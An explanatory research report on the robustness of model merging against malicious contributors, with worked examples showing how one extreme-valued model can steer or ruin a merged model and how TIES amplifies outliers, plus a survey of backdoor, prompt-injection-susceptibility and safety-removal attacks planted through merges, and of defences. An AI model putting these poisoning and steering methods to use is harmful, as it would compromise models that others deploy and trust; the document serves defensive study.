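# Robustness of model merging against malicious models with extreme parameter values

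## What model merging is and why outsiders' models get into it

Model merging combines the parameters of several trained neural networks into one network. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a network's output for a given input. A large language model has billions of them. Merging only does arithmetic on these numbers, so it needs neither the original training data nor another expensive training run. *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) contrasts merging with ensembling, an older method in which every network stays in memory and processes each input, and a final step combines their answers. A merged model needs no more memory or computation to run than any one of the models merged into it.

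Most merging starts from a base model, a network pretrained on a large body of general data. Fine-tuning trains the base model further on a smaller, specialised dataset, such as mathematics problems or Japanese text, which shifts its parameters somewhat. Subtracting each of the base model's parameters from the corresponding parameter of the fine-tuned model gives a list of the changes that fine-tuning made. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues named this list a task vector. Adding the whole task vector to the base model reproduces the fine-tuned model, and adding half of it gives parameters halfway between those of the two models. All the models must have the same architecture so that their parameters correspond one to one.

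### The merge formula

The person or organisation that collects the models and combines them is the merger. With n contributed models, whose task vectors are τ₁ to τₙ, the merger computes:

merged model = base model + c₁τ₁ + c₂τ₂ + … + cₙτₙ

Each c is a merging coefficient, which sets how much of one task vector enters the sum. Whoever merges the models chooses the coefficients, and the contributors supply the vectors.

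A toy network with three parameters is enough to see the formula at work. Suppose three contributors, A, B and C, each fine-tune the same base model:

| Model | Parameters | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Base | (1.0, 2.0, −1.0) | |
| A | (1.6, 2.1, −1.2) | (0.6, 0.1, −0.2) |
| B | (1.3, 1.6, −0.9) | (0.3, −0.4, 0.1) |
| C | (1.0, 1.7, −0.6) | (0.0, −0.3, 0.4) |

The three task vectors add up to (0.9, −0.6, 0.3). With a coefficient of 1/3 for each, the merger adds (0.3, −0.2, 0.1) to the base and gets (1.3, 1.8, −0.9).

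This is simple averaging, in which every coefficient is 1/n, so each model's share shrinks as more models join. Because the coefficients sum to 1, the base model cancels out and the result is the mean of the contributed models, as in the middle column.

Task arithmetic, the method of Ilharco and colleagues, instead multiplies the sum of the task vectors by one coefficient, often 0.3. In the example, this gives (1.27, 1.82, −0.91). If the person merging the models adds more of them but keeps the coefficient at 0.3, each model's weight stays the same, and the weights of ten models add up to 3.

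TIES-Merging (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) is designed to keep models from cancelling each other's useful changes. It first trims each task vector, keeping only the largest changes (the top 20% in the standard recipe) and setting the rest to zero. Then, for each parameter, it picks the sign whose values have the larger total magnitude and averages only the remaining values with that sign. If the merger in the example keeps the two largest entries of each vector, the third parameter has −0.2 from A and 0.4 from C. The positive total is larger, so A's value is discarded and the merged change is 0.4, where simple averaging gave 0.1. Because both the trimming and the choice of sign depend on size, the method has its own weakness when one model's values are huge.

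The 0.3 coefficient is a convention with some evidence behind it. Ilharco and colleagues found that values between 0.3 and 0.5 came close to the best result in many of their experiments, but they also saw large variation and advised tuning the coefficient on held-out examples. On one image model, Yadav and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 60.4% for task arithmetic at a fixed 0.4, 65.8% for simple averaging, and 70.1% for task arithmetic after tuning. Someone merging models without test data has to guess the coefficient. This report uses "naive averaging" to mean merging with fixed coefficients, whether 1/n or 0.3, chosen without inspecting the models.

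### Why averaging can work at all

Averaging two working networks that were trained separately from scratch usually does not produce a working network. A network's internal units have no natural order, so two networks may compute the same thing with their units arranged differently. Averaging them position by position then mixes unrelated features, which typically ruins performance even when both networks are equally accurate, as Song and Zheng explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026).

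Fine-tuned models escape this problem because they start from the same base and stay close to it. Pretraining has already given each unit its role, and fine-tuning mostly preserves that role. The models also tend to remain in the same low-lying region of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, so a straight line between two of them does not cross a region of high error. Song and Zheng give a bound that makes the role of distance explicit. For two trained models θ₁ and θ₂,

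loss of the average − average of the two losses ≤ (L/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Here ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the straight-line distance between the two models' parameters, and L limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Doubling the distance quadruples the damage the bound allows. The actual damage may be far smaller, but the bound is only useful when the models are close together.

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned an image model separately on eight classification tasks, from satellite photographs to traffic signs, and merged the results. Merged pairs kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialised models, and merging all eight kept 91.2%. A single model trained on all eight tasks together reached 99.4% of the specialised models' accuracy, so merging saves compute but loses some accuracy.

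*When Privacy Hurts Mergeability* (2026) provides more recent evidence on distance. It studies models trained with differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that a model reveals little about any single record. Its remedy, DP-Merging, penalises each model for moving away from the base and also trains it to tolerate small shifts in its parameters. With TIES as the merging method, DP-Merging raised the average score over eight tasks from 57.5 to 62.1. Because DP-Merging combines two changes, the gain can't be attributed to distance alone.

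All of this assumes that contributors fine-tuned their models honestly. Honest fine-tuning produces models near the base model, but the merge formula does not require contributed models to be made that way.

### Merging inside one organisation

The assumption is fairly safe when one company trains all the models being merged. Cohere's *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a commercial language model with 111 billion parameters, describes such a case in detail. Cohere first trained a general instruction-following model. It then trained six experts from that model, for code, safety, mathematics, multilingual use, long documents and answering from retrieved texts, and merged them into one. Finally, it trained six new experts from the merged model, using reinforcement learning and related methods, and merged those too.

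In both rounds, Cohere merged the models by taking a weighted average of their parameters, with weights that sum to 1. Staff searched for the weights by hand, raising an expert's weight when the merged model was weak in that expert's area and then trying small variations. Cohere also tried more complex methods, including task vectors, but saw no significant improvement. Merging was attractive partly because separate teams could work on separate skills in parallel and rebalance the final model without retraining it.

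Some experts damaged others in the merge even though colleagues had trained them all. To find the harmful ones, Cohere's engineers made leave-one-out merges, dropping one expert at a time and checking whether the rest improved. They traced some of the damage to small inconsistencies in style or formatting between the experts' training data, and fixed this by mixing a little data from the other domains into each expert's training.

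That fix depends on controlling how every model in the merge is trained. Cohere could check an expert model's training data, change the training recipe and retrain the model, and it tracked the results with 500 evaluation metrics. It also trained the merged model further in a final "polishing" phase, partly to repair flaws that merging had introduced. Someone who merges a downloaded model has only the model file and perhaps a description of it.

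### Models from strangers and from partners

The method has used outsiders' models from the start. In their original paper, Ilharco and colleagues searched Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing models, and found 427 models compatible with a language model they had fine-tuned. They tried adding each one's task vector, picked the best using held-out data, and raised the average score on four text tasks from 78.1 to 78.6. In another experiment, they merged pairs drawn from six downloaded models, chosen partly for popularity, and the merged pairs kept 96.7% of the specialised models' performance.

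The supply of published models has grown greatly since then. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, counted 1.86 million models on the platform. Merges were considerably rarer among them than other kinds of derived model, so merging is much less common than other ways of reusing a published model. It is still easy to do, though. *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024) presents a free toolkit that people had already used to merge thousands of models, and merged models have at times held top places on a public ranking of open language models.

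People who merge models can often learn little about the models they download. Laufer and colleagues found that only 67% of the models they studied had a model card, the page on which a developer describes a model's training, uses and risks. Derived models nearly always had one, but on average it was about half as long as the parent model's, and about 30% of derived models had a card with wording typical of automatically generated text.

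Merging whatever models are available also appears to bring only modest gains. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) took four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and merged random subsets of twelve public fine-tuned versions of each. Of six merging methods, only task arithmetic, here with a coefficient of 1.0, reliably beat the base model, and its gains were generally under 1%. TIES stayed close to the base model's score, although it had beaten task arithmetic in the original TIES paper's tests on models trained for clearly separate tasks.

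Someone merging models therefore has good reason to look for models with particular skills. *RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a Japanese mathematics model whose makers merged community models chosen for their Japanese and mathematical reasoning. The paper points out that an attacker can meet this demand by publishing a model that is good at a popular task.

Outside models are also accepted when the training data cannot be shared. Hospitals or competing firms may be unable to pool their records, but each can privately fine-tune a copy of the same base model and hand over only the result. *Model Merging* (2026) treats merging as a practical necessity in such cases. Partners are easier to hold to account than anonymous uploaders, but whoever merges their models may know even less about each one. In *Efficient Decentralized Multi-task Dataset Valuation via Model Merging* (2026),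 several data sellers each train a model and hide its parameters behind random masks, so the buyer sees only the merged model. This protects the sellers but rules out any defence that requires examining the models individually.

Some groups prefer to merge models without a central party. *Conflict-Free Replicated Data Types for Neural Network Model Merging* (2026) describes a design for research consortia whose members combine models directly with one another. The basic design ensures that all members get the same merged model. Protection against members who deliberately submit bad models is an additional requirement.

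### How merging differs from federated learning

Merging models trained on private data resembles federated learning, which is where most of the theory about resisting bad contributors comes from. In federated learning, a central server sends the current model to many devices or institutions. Each trains it briefly on its own data and returns an update, and the server combines the updates into a new model. The server then repeats the process, whereas a merge usually happens once.

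Mathematically, merging is federated learning with a single round. Tao, Mason and colleagues show in *Task Arithmetic Through The Lens Of One-Shot Federated Learning* (2024) that task arithmetic on T models with coefficient λ is identical to one round of federated averaging, the standard federated method, if the server moves the model by λT times the average update. When λ = 1/T, this is simple averaging. Results about how to combine vectors safely in one round therefore apply directly to merging.

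Results that depend on repeated merging do not apply to a single merge. In the analysis by Tao and colleagues, one part of the error is proportional to B², where B limits how far the base model is from the best possible joint model. This part falls to B²/R over R rounds but stays at full size in a single merge, which is one more reason to start from a good base. Differences between the contributors' data add an error that longer local training does not remove. The analysis assumes convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with no separate valleys, unlike those of neural networks, so it is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

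Repetition also affects security. A federated server can watch how a participant behaves over many rounds, and honest updates in later rounds may undo some of the harm from a bad one. Someone merging models typically gets one file from each contributor, and any damage stays unless somebody trains the merged model further. But the person merging has more time to examine the models if they are individually visible, and can repeat the merge with one left out, which takes little work beyond the testing.

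Participants in federated learning also usually work on the same task and send small updates, whereas people merging models often choose them because they do different things. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors from different tasks were close to orthogonal, meaning they pointed in nearly unrelated directions. A rule that keeps what most contributors agree on therefore has less agreement to rely on.

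### The stranger's share of the final weights

A company that uses an outside model as a separate component can restrict the model's inputs and switch it off later. Merging removes that separation, because every parameter of the final network includes the contributor's value for that position multiplied by a coefficient. Zhang and colleagues call this "direct write access to model weights". The company sets the coefficient, but the result depends just as much on the values the contributor chose. At a coefficient of 0.3, a change of 0.1 in a contributed parameter moves the merged one by 0.03, and a change of 1,000 moves it by 300. Naive averaging applies both changes without checking whether either came from fine-tuning.

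## How one model with extreme values takes over an average

A single contributor who knows the coefficients and what everyone else submitted can completely control the result of naive averaging. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved this for distributed training in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. In distributed training, many computers (the workers) each estimate the gradient, and a central server usually averages the estimates to work out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. Some workers may crash, miscalculate or deliberately send false estimates. Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything at all. The paper assumes the worst case, in which Byzantine workers know the server's rule and what every other worker sends.

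### The lemma and its proof

Suppose the server receives n vectors, V₁ to Vₙ, and computes

F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ

where the λs are fixed numbers and none of them is zero. Let U be any vector of the same length. The lemma states that one Byzantine worker can make F equal U.

To prove it, let worker n be the Byzantine one and let it submit

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

The server multiplies this by λₙ, which cancels the division and leaves U minus the honest workers' total contribution. It then adds that contribution, which gives U. The only condition is that λₙ is nonzero, because the formula divides by it.

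The same argument applies to merging because it does not require the vectors to be gradients. In a weighted average of whole models, with coefficients that sum to 1, the Vs are the models' parameters and U is the model the attacker wants. In task arithmetic, the Vs are task vectors and U is the wanted model minus the base model. The consequences are more direct in merging than in training, because U determines the finished network rather than one update among thousands.

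Blanchard and colleagues mention setting λₙ to zero as a countermeasure, but the server would first have to identify the Byzantine worker. Someone who fixes the coefficients in advance cannot do this. The lemma does not cover coefficients learned from data, since these can depend on what a contributor submits.

### One weight across five models

Take a single parameter for which four honest models have the values 0.021, 0.019, 0.020 and 0.022. Their average is 0.0205. A fifth contributor submits 1000, and the average becomes

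(0.021 + 0.019 + 0.020 + 0.022 + 1000) / 5 ≈ 200.02

This is nearly 10,000 times the honest average, and the four honest values have no visible effect on it.

Suppose the fifth contributor wants the average to be −0.5. The five values must then add up to −2.5. The four honest values add up to 0.082, so the fifth must be −2.582. In general, to shift an equally weighted average of n models away from the honest average, a contributor must deviate from the honest average by n times the desired shift. A small shift therefore takes only a small deviation. To raise the average from 0.0205 to 0.03, the fifth value need only be 0.068, about three times the size of the others.

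An attacker needs to know less to destroy a merge than to steer it. A contributor who submits 1000 to a merge of five models doesn't need to know anything about the other four. As long as their values are ordinary, the average ends up near 200, and with fifty models a larger number would do the same damage. To make the average exactly −0.5, the contributor must know the sum of the honest values and the coefficient.

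A contributor who knows the honest values only roughly can still get fairly close to the target. Someone who assumed the honest values were all zero would submit −2.5 and get an average of −0.484. A wrong guess about the coefficient causes a larger error. If nine honest models with the same average took part instead of four, submitting −2.582 would produce only about −0.24.

*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) gives an example of steering in which one bad vector reverses the direction of the average. The bad vector cancels the honest ones and adds −g, where g is the true gradient, so the average of all n vectors is −g/n. With g = 0.02 in the five-model example, the bad value is −0.102 and the average is −0.004. The merged parameter has the wrong sign, although the bad value is only about five times as large in magnitude as the honest ones.

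### The breakdown point of the mean

Statisticians measure this weakness with the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad inputs that can move a combining rule's output arbitrarily far. If m of n honest inputs are replaced with any values, the breakdown point is m/n for the smallest m that lets the output move without limit. *Non-asymptotic robustness analysis of regression depth median* (2020) traces the idea to work by Hodges in 1967 and the version for finite samples to Donoho and Huber in 1983.

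Replacing one input x with x′ changes the mean of n inputs by (x′ − x)/n. Since n is fixed and the contributor can make x′ as large as they like, the change has no limit. One bad input is therefore enough to break the mean, so its breakdown point is 1/n. No rule can have a lower breakdown point, because at least one input must be replaced. Resistant rules such as the median have a breakdown point of about one half.

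Each model in an equal average of n models has a weight of 1/n, which is 20% with five models and 1% with a hundred. Adding honest contributors dilutes any particular bad value, but it does not protect the average, because the bad contributor can submit a proportionally larger value to compensate.

Someone who uploads a bad model adds it to the honest ones rather than replacing one of them. Donoho and Huber also defined a breakdown point for this case. For the mean, it is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of honest inputs. With four honest models and one bad one, it is again 1/5.

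The breakdown point covers only unlimited movement. If the honest models agree on 0.02 and the average is −0.004, that is not a breakdown, but a contributor who causes shifts like this in millions of parameters at once may do serious harm. A high breakdown point rules out the result of 200 in the example but may still allow smaller shifts.

### Why a smaller coefficient only delays the failure

Multiplying every task vector by a very small coefficient does not prevent this, because a malicious contributor can submit larger values. At a coefficient of 0.01, an entry of 1000 moves the merged parameter by 10. At 0.001 it moves the parameter by only 1, but an entry of a million would move it by 1000. The lemma's formula for the bad vector includes a division by λₙ, so if the coefficient is divided by ten, the contributor only has to multiply the vector by ten. The small coefficient also shrinks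 the honest contributions, which nobody enlarges to compensate.

Experiments with honest models show the same trade-off. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, merged two public specialists, one for mathematics and one for code, both built on the 7-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5. The base model averaged 68.0 on six benchmarks, the mathematics model 61.5 and the code model 64.8. Lee and colleagues averaged the two task vectors, multiplied the average by a number between 0.3 and 1, and added the result to the base:

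| Multiplier on the average | Six-benchmark score | Maths word problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 28.8 | 0.0 |
| 0.7 | 35.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 49.5 | 23.0 |
| 0.3 | 63.4 | 69.2 |
| Base model, no merge | 68.0 | 83.8 |

Smaller multipliers did less damage, but even at 0.3 the merge was worse than the base model. When Lee and colleagues also shrank the average to 2.2% of its length, the score was 68.1, practically the same as the base model's, because hardly anything of the two specialists was left in the merge. Someone merging honest models can at least search for a coefficient that works, but a Byzantine contributor who knows the coefficient can scale the bad vector to match.

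### How TIES-Merging amplifies an extreme value

TIES-Merging discards some values before it averages the rest, so it might seem safer than a plain average. With extreme values it can be worse. Suppose that the entries of four task vectors for one parameter are 0.02, 0.03, 0.01 and −1000. Their plain average is about −250. The algorithm published by Yadav and colleagues handles them in three steps:

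1. **Trimming.** The algorithm picks the top 20% of entries for each model separately, so it compares −1000 only with other entries from the same contributor. The value survives unless a fifth of that contributor's entries are even larger.
2. **Choosing a sign.** Even if all three honest entries survive, the four entries add up to −999.94, so the chosen sign is negative.
3. **Averaging the entries that agree.** Only −1000 is negative. The algorithm divides by the number of agreeing entries, which is one, and the result is −1000.

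The standard recipe then multiplies the result by 1 and adds it to the base model. The merged parameter moves four times as far as it would under a plain average.

A plain average divides a bad value by the number of models. Yadav and colleagues deliberately removed that division so that a useful change in one model would not shrink just because the other models left the parameter alone. As a result, a harmful change may not shrink either. This matters most when the bad value and the honest values have opposite signs. An entry of +1000 would have the same sign as the honest values, and if all three of those survived trimming, TIES would average all four and get about 250, the same as the plain average.

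The bad value does not have to be extreme to control the TIES result. The honest entries in the example add up to 0.06, so an entry of −0.07 is enough to decide the sign, and TIES returns −0.07. The plain average would be −0.0025. Steering the result also takes less knowledge than with a plain average, because a contributor whose value has the opposite sign and outweighs the others combined gets exactly that value without knowing theirs precisely. Trimming limits how many parameters one model can affect, but 20% of a 7-billion-parameter model is still 1.4 billion parameters.

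Hitit and colleagues saw a milder version of this with non-malicious public language models. When they raised the TIES coefficient, the merged task vector quickly grew longer and accuracy fell. They attribute the growth to trimming, which leaves fewer opposing values to cancel one another. A normalised form of task arithmetic stayed stable for coefficients from 0.1 to 1.9.

### Honest models with unusually long task vectors

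Training choices can also make one model much larger than the others by accident. In *DisTaC*, Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) tested what this does to a merge. They fine-tuned CLIP, a widely used image model, separately on eight classification tasks. In the usual benchmark, all eight models have the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Yoshida and colleagues trained one of the eight at ten times that rate and merged it with seven ordinary ones. They repeated this with each task in turn and averaged the results.

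The higher rate made the task vectors 5 to 7 times as long, by a similar factor in every layer. The models still worked well individually, with an average accuracy of 89.3% compared with 89.9% in the usual benchmark. The merges suffered much more:

| Merging method | Usual benchmark (%) | One long task vector (%) | After DisTaC's repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 70.4 | 63.6 | 70.0 |
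| TIES | 74.0 | 59.1 | 73.1 |
| WUDI-Merging | 85.5 | 49.2 | 84.4 |
| Iso-CTS | 81.0 | 78.1 | 80.3 |

The paper's text reports losses of up to 14%, but its results table contains larger ones, including those for TIES and WUDI-Merging, a recent method that needs no data. Iso-CTS, which evens out the strength of the main directions in each weight matrix, lost little here and nothing on a larger version of CLIP. Yoshida and colleagues found similar failures in language models. On four text classification tasks, the score for task arithmetic with Llama 2 7B fell from 75.9 to 55.3 when the task vectors differed in length.

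They explain the losses with some simple geometry. Take two perpendicular task vectors and let δ be the length of the shorter one divided by the length of the longer one. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For the sum of the two task vectors,

cosine with the longer vector = 1/√(1 + δ²)

cosine with the shorter vector = δ/√(1 + δ²)

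When the lengths are equal, both cosines are 0.71. When one vector is six times as long as the other, they are 0.99 and 0.16, so the merged model comes almost entirely from the longer vector. A shared coefficient changes the length of the sum but not its direction, which helps explain why accuracy fell even though the researchers tuned that coefficient on validation data.

Yoshida and colleagues advise shrinking the longer task vector rather than stretching the shorter ones. When they scaled down individual models' task vectors, the models stayed accurate over a wide range of scales. But when they tripled the vectors' length, every model did worse than the base model before fine-tuning.

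But shrinking alone recovered only a little of the accuracy lost in merging. DisTaC therefore shrinks the long vector to the average length of the others, then trains the shrunken model for 500 steps to reproduce the original model's outputs on unlabelled images. The training takes only a few seconds, but it assumes that the original model is worth imitating. If the original were malicious, the training could restore its harmful behaviour with a less conspicuous vector.

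### Why accidental extremes matter for security

Vectors of unequal length are probably more common in practice than the usual benchmarks suggest, because the models in those benchmarks are all trained in the same way. *Task Alignment* (De Jorge, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) examined models for laser-scanner data and for a mix of visual tasks, including depth estimation and reconstructing human bodies in 3D. The vectors had very unequal lengths, and their average pointed mostly towards the longest ones. In tests on subsets of the mixed tasks, merging worked best for the two models with the shortest and most similar vectors and got worse whenever the researchers added the human-body model.

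Task-vector length was also the best predictor of harmful merges in the language-model experiments of Lee and colleagues. Seven of the 22 merges performed far worse than the base model. A score computed from the coefficient, the number of models and the average squared size of the task-vector entries was higher for all seven than for any of the fifteen harmless merges. Measures of how much the models disagreed in sign were often higher for harmless merges than for harmful ones.

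The same researchers then caused a collapse through ordinary training. They trained one small model on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts. After each had trained on a billion words or word fragments, merging them did no harm. After about another billion at five times the learning rate, both models were better at predicting text from their own fields, but their merge scored 35.8, against 56.1 for the base model.

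A merger therefore needs some protection against large values even if every contributor is honest. The simplest candidate is to rescale all task vectors to the length of the shortest before averaging. This removes the advantage of a huge vector, but de Jorge and colleagues found that it did not perform well. In one merge of three Llama models, Lee and colleagues found that rescaling kept every method within half a point of the base model's score of 60.2, whereas an ordinary average without rescaling reached 62.0. A malicious contributor can also exploit the rule by submitting a nearly unchanged copy of the base model. Its task vector has almost zero length, so the rule shrinks all the others to match.

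Rejecting long vectors outright has a different drawback, because it would exclude competent models like the ones Yoshida and colleagues trained at the higher learning rate. Someone merging models could safely reject a value of 1000 among values of 0.02, which is far outside anything in these experiments, but smaller manipulations are harder to tell from honest variation. Suppose seven honest task vectors have equal length and are perpendicular to one another, as task vectors from different tasks roughly are. By the lemma, an eighth contributor who knows all seven can cancel them in an equal average and return the merged model to the base. The vector needed is only √7, or about 2.6, times as long as each honest one, while a higher learning rate alone made honest vectors 5 to 7 times as long.

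## What a malicious contributor may want, know and control

An attacker who wants to cancel seven honest task vectors must know all seven exactly, and few people who upload a model to a public platform do. Researchers who test an attack or a defence therefore start from a threat model, a list of assumptions about what the attacker wants and can do. In merging, threat models differ mainly in what the contributor wants, what they know, how many of the merged models they control, and whether those models must perform well.

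### How a bad model gets into a merge

*BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes two settings. In one, the attacker publishes a model on an open platform and shows that it beats other models at its task. Someone who wants that skill downloads the model and merges it with others. In the other, several companies train models on private data and pool them. One company secretly gives its model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

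An attacker on a platform has to persuade a stranger to pick the model, whereas a company in a pool already knows its model will be merged. The company may also know more, since partners probably agree in advance on the tasks and the merging method, although *BadMerging* does not assume this. But the partners know who supplied each model.

*DiffSafeMerge* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) considers an automated service that takes image-generating diffusion models from public repositories or several contributors and merges them into one. Once the service has admitted a model, nobody inspects it by hand, and the defence is not allowed to exclude it just because it looks suspicious.

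### Three aims

A saboteur wants the merged model to fail and doesn't care how, while other attackers want a working model with one added behaviour. *BadMerging* distinguishes attacks on the contributor's own task from attacks on someone else's. In one example of the second kind, the attacker contributes a model that recognises everyday objects, and another contributor supplies one that reads traffic signs. The merged model then classifies a 120 km/h sign with the attacker's trigger on it as a stop sign.

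In *RogueMerge*, Zhang and colleagues test four weaknesses that an attacker can plant in a merged language model. One is a backdoor. The others make the model more likely to obey instructions hidden in its input, answer harmful requests it should refuse, or reveal the operator's confidential instructions. By default these three need no trigger, so the person merging the models can discover them by trying the right prompts. The attacker can avoid this by adding a trigger.

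The third aim is to stop others from reusing a model. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) reverses the usual roles by treating the owner who makes a released model unmergeable as the defender and anyone who merges it anyway as the adversary.

### What the attacker knows

At one extreme, the Byzantine assumption is that bad workers have full knowledge, and Blanchard and colleagues add that they can cooperate. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) also lets them report a false loss, which would undermine any rule that simply trusts contributors who report low error.

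Few real attackers know everything about a merge, but assuming that they do is useful because a defense that works against such an attacker also works against one who knows less. The assumption is also sometimes plausible. Popular models are public, so an attacker can download the ones someone is likely to merge, and much of current practice uses a few standard algorithms and coefficients.

Most research on backdoors in merging assumes that the attacker knows much less. The attacker in *BadMerging* has data for one task and access to the public base model, but does not know the other tasks, the merging algorithm or the coefficients. To attack another contributor's task, the attacker also needs a few images of the target class. *Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes similar assumptions for language models, as do two papers on defences, *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) and *Mitigating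 the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024).

Not knowing the coefficient makes it harder to plant a behaviour, because ordinary backdoors tend to fade when the merger scales the model down. The attacker in *RogueMerge* therefore prepares for a range of likely coefficients, which the paper gives as 0.25 to 0.4 in common practice. An attacker who only wants to damage the merged model can submit larger values instead.

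*DiffSafeMerge* assumes an attacker between these extremes. The attacker may know the base model, merging rule, coefficients and defence, but cannot tamper with the service's copy of the base model, its test images or its computation.

### One model or several

*BadMerging*, *Merge Hijacking* and *RogueMerge* all assume the attacker controls one model. Blanchard and colleagues allow several malicious contributors and show why a rule that withstands one may fail against two.

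Two colluding contributors can defeat a merging rule that tries to avoid outliers by keeping only the value with the smallest total squared distance to the others, which is always the value nearest the average. Suppose honest contributors submit 0.021, 0.019, 0.020 and 0.022, and a malicious one submits 1000. The average is about 200, and the rule keeps 0.022. If an accomplice also submits 200.02, the average of all six values is about 200.02, and the rule keeps the accomplice's value because the 1000 has moved the average close to it.

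Models designed to work together can also look harmless individually. In *From Purity to Peril*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models whose shared backdoor worked only after merging. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built pairs of language models that mostly refused harmful requests before merging but often complied afterward. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) reports a similar effect with adapters, small sets of added parameters that people share in place of whole models.

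Such attacks depend on the person merging the models picking the whole set. *Colluding LoRA* finds that two or three adapters best balance the attack's strength and practicality. One attacker could publish them all by opening several accounts or taking over someone else's. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, a guide from the security nonprofit OWASP, warns that published models come with no strong guarantee of origin.

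### Whether the model has to be good

Unlike a Byzantine contributor, an attacker on a public platform usually has to keep both the uploaded model and the merged model performing well. Yuan and colleagues require the uploaded model to do about as well on its advertised task as an honest one, because the user may check it before merging. The merged model must also do about as well on every task as a merge of only honest models, or the user may discard it.

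*RogueMerge* adds that the model's parameters should not look abnormal. It also points out that the victim has no clean merge to compare the result with, and can only check whether it is good enough. *LoBAM* (2024), another attack paper, plots the parameters of 60 honest and 20 malicious models after compressing each layer to three dimensions, and finds the two groups indistinguishable. Such a plot could hide individual extreme values, so it is weaker evidence than a search for them.

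The main threat models compare as follows:

| Work | Aim | Knowledge | Models controlled | Must they perform well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchard and colleagues | Any, including stopping training | The rule and all other vectors | Several, acting together | No |
| *BadMerging* | Backdoor | Base model and own task | One | Yes, before and after merging |
| *Merge Hijacking* | Backdoor | Base model and own task | One | Yes, before and after merging |
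| *RogueMerge* | Backdoor or three other weaknesses | Base model, own task and likely coefficients | One | Yes, with ordinary-looking parameters |
| *DiffSafeMerge* | Backdoor in an image generator | Possibly the rule, coefficients and defence | One or more | Normal images must look plausible |
| Li and colleagues | Removing safety training | Both models in the merge | Two | Yes, and each must seem safe alone |

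### What the merger can use in defence

The defender's most basic resource is access to the weights. *RogueMerge* assumes that the defender can examine every submitted task vector and the merged model, so the defender can find a value of 1000 among values of 0.02 in one pass through the file. A buyer who receives only the sum of masked models cannot check the individual models this way.

Trusted data are examples that no contributor could tamper with. The service in *DiffSafeMerge* has a small set of clean, unlabelled images and a trusted copy of the base model. It uses the images to limit the cost of its defence:

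error of the protected merge ≤ 1.02 × error of the unprotected merge

This limit measures the protected merge against the unprotected one, so it suits attacks that leave normal performance intact. If a model with extreme parameter values ruined the unprotected merge, the protected merge could perform just as badly and still meet the limit.

Many resistant rules also need a known limit on the number of bad contributors. Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, selects a vector close to most of its neighbours. Their guarantee for n contributors, of whom at most f are bad, requires

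2f + 2 < n

The guarantee covers up to f malicious models, where f can be 1 in a merge of five models and 3 in a merge of ten. With three or four models, f must be 0, so the guarantee covers no attacker. *RogueMerge* describes merges of three to five tasks as common practice, and at that size the guarantee covers at most one malicious model. A group of known companies may have grounds for assuming such a limit, but on a public platform, where one person can hold several accounts, the assumption is largely a guess.

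Finally, whoever merges the models can test the result. Ordinary tests quickly reveal a ruined merge, and leave-one-out merges like Cohere's can show which model caused the damage. Such tests are much less useful against a backdoor, because the tester does not know the trigger.

### Who would submit openly extreme values

A model with values of 1000 where others have 0.02 will normally fail at its own task, so nobody would choose it for its skill. If someone merged it anyway, the result would be useless and would probably never reach the attacker's intended users. An attacker who wants to plant a behaviour therefore has good reason to keep the parameters moderate. The main exception is a model altered so that it still works alone but fails in a merge.

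A model with openly extreme values is thus more likely to come from a saboteur or an accident. If the person merging the models tests the result, even a saboteur gains little beyond wasting some time. A damaged file or a software error can also produce huge values without anyone intending it.

A failed merge alone is poor evidence of an attack or an unusual learning rate. Yoshida and colleagues found that label smoothing, a common training option that makes a model's predictions less confident, reduced the relative accuracy of merges by up to 24%, even though nobody had attacked the merges and the learning rate was the usual one.

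Extreme values remain a plausible threat where models enter a merge without individual checks. A hospital or company might contribute a damaged model to a pool whose members have agreed not to inspect one another's parameters. An automated service might merge whatever it receives, and such services may become more common, since Song and Zheng name automated merging as a direction for future research. However, an automated service that chose models by their results on held-out data, as Ilharco and colleagues did, would almost certainly not select one with extreme values.

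### Known cases outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, no malicious merge appears to have been documented outside the laboratory. OWASP warns that attackers can exploit merging to get around reviews, and it describes one scenario, involving a merging or file-conversion service, as an actual attack. That scenario is based on the security company HiddenLayer's work on file conversion.

Attackers use model platforms to spread ordinary malware. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a counterfeit of an OpenAI model that reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a similar malicious script, including one whose name described the model as merged. The scripts stole data from users' computers, and the attacks did not involve the models' parameters.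 The download figures were probably inflated, which suggests that an attacker can sometimes get a model chosen without making it good.

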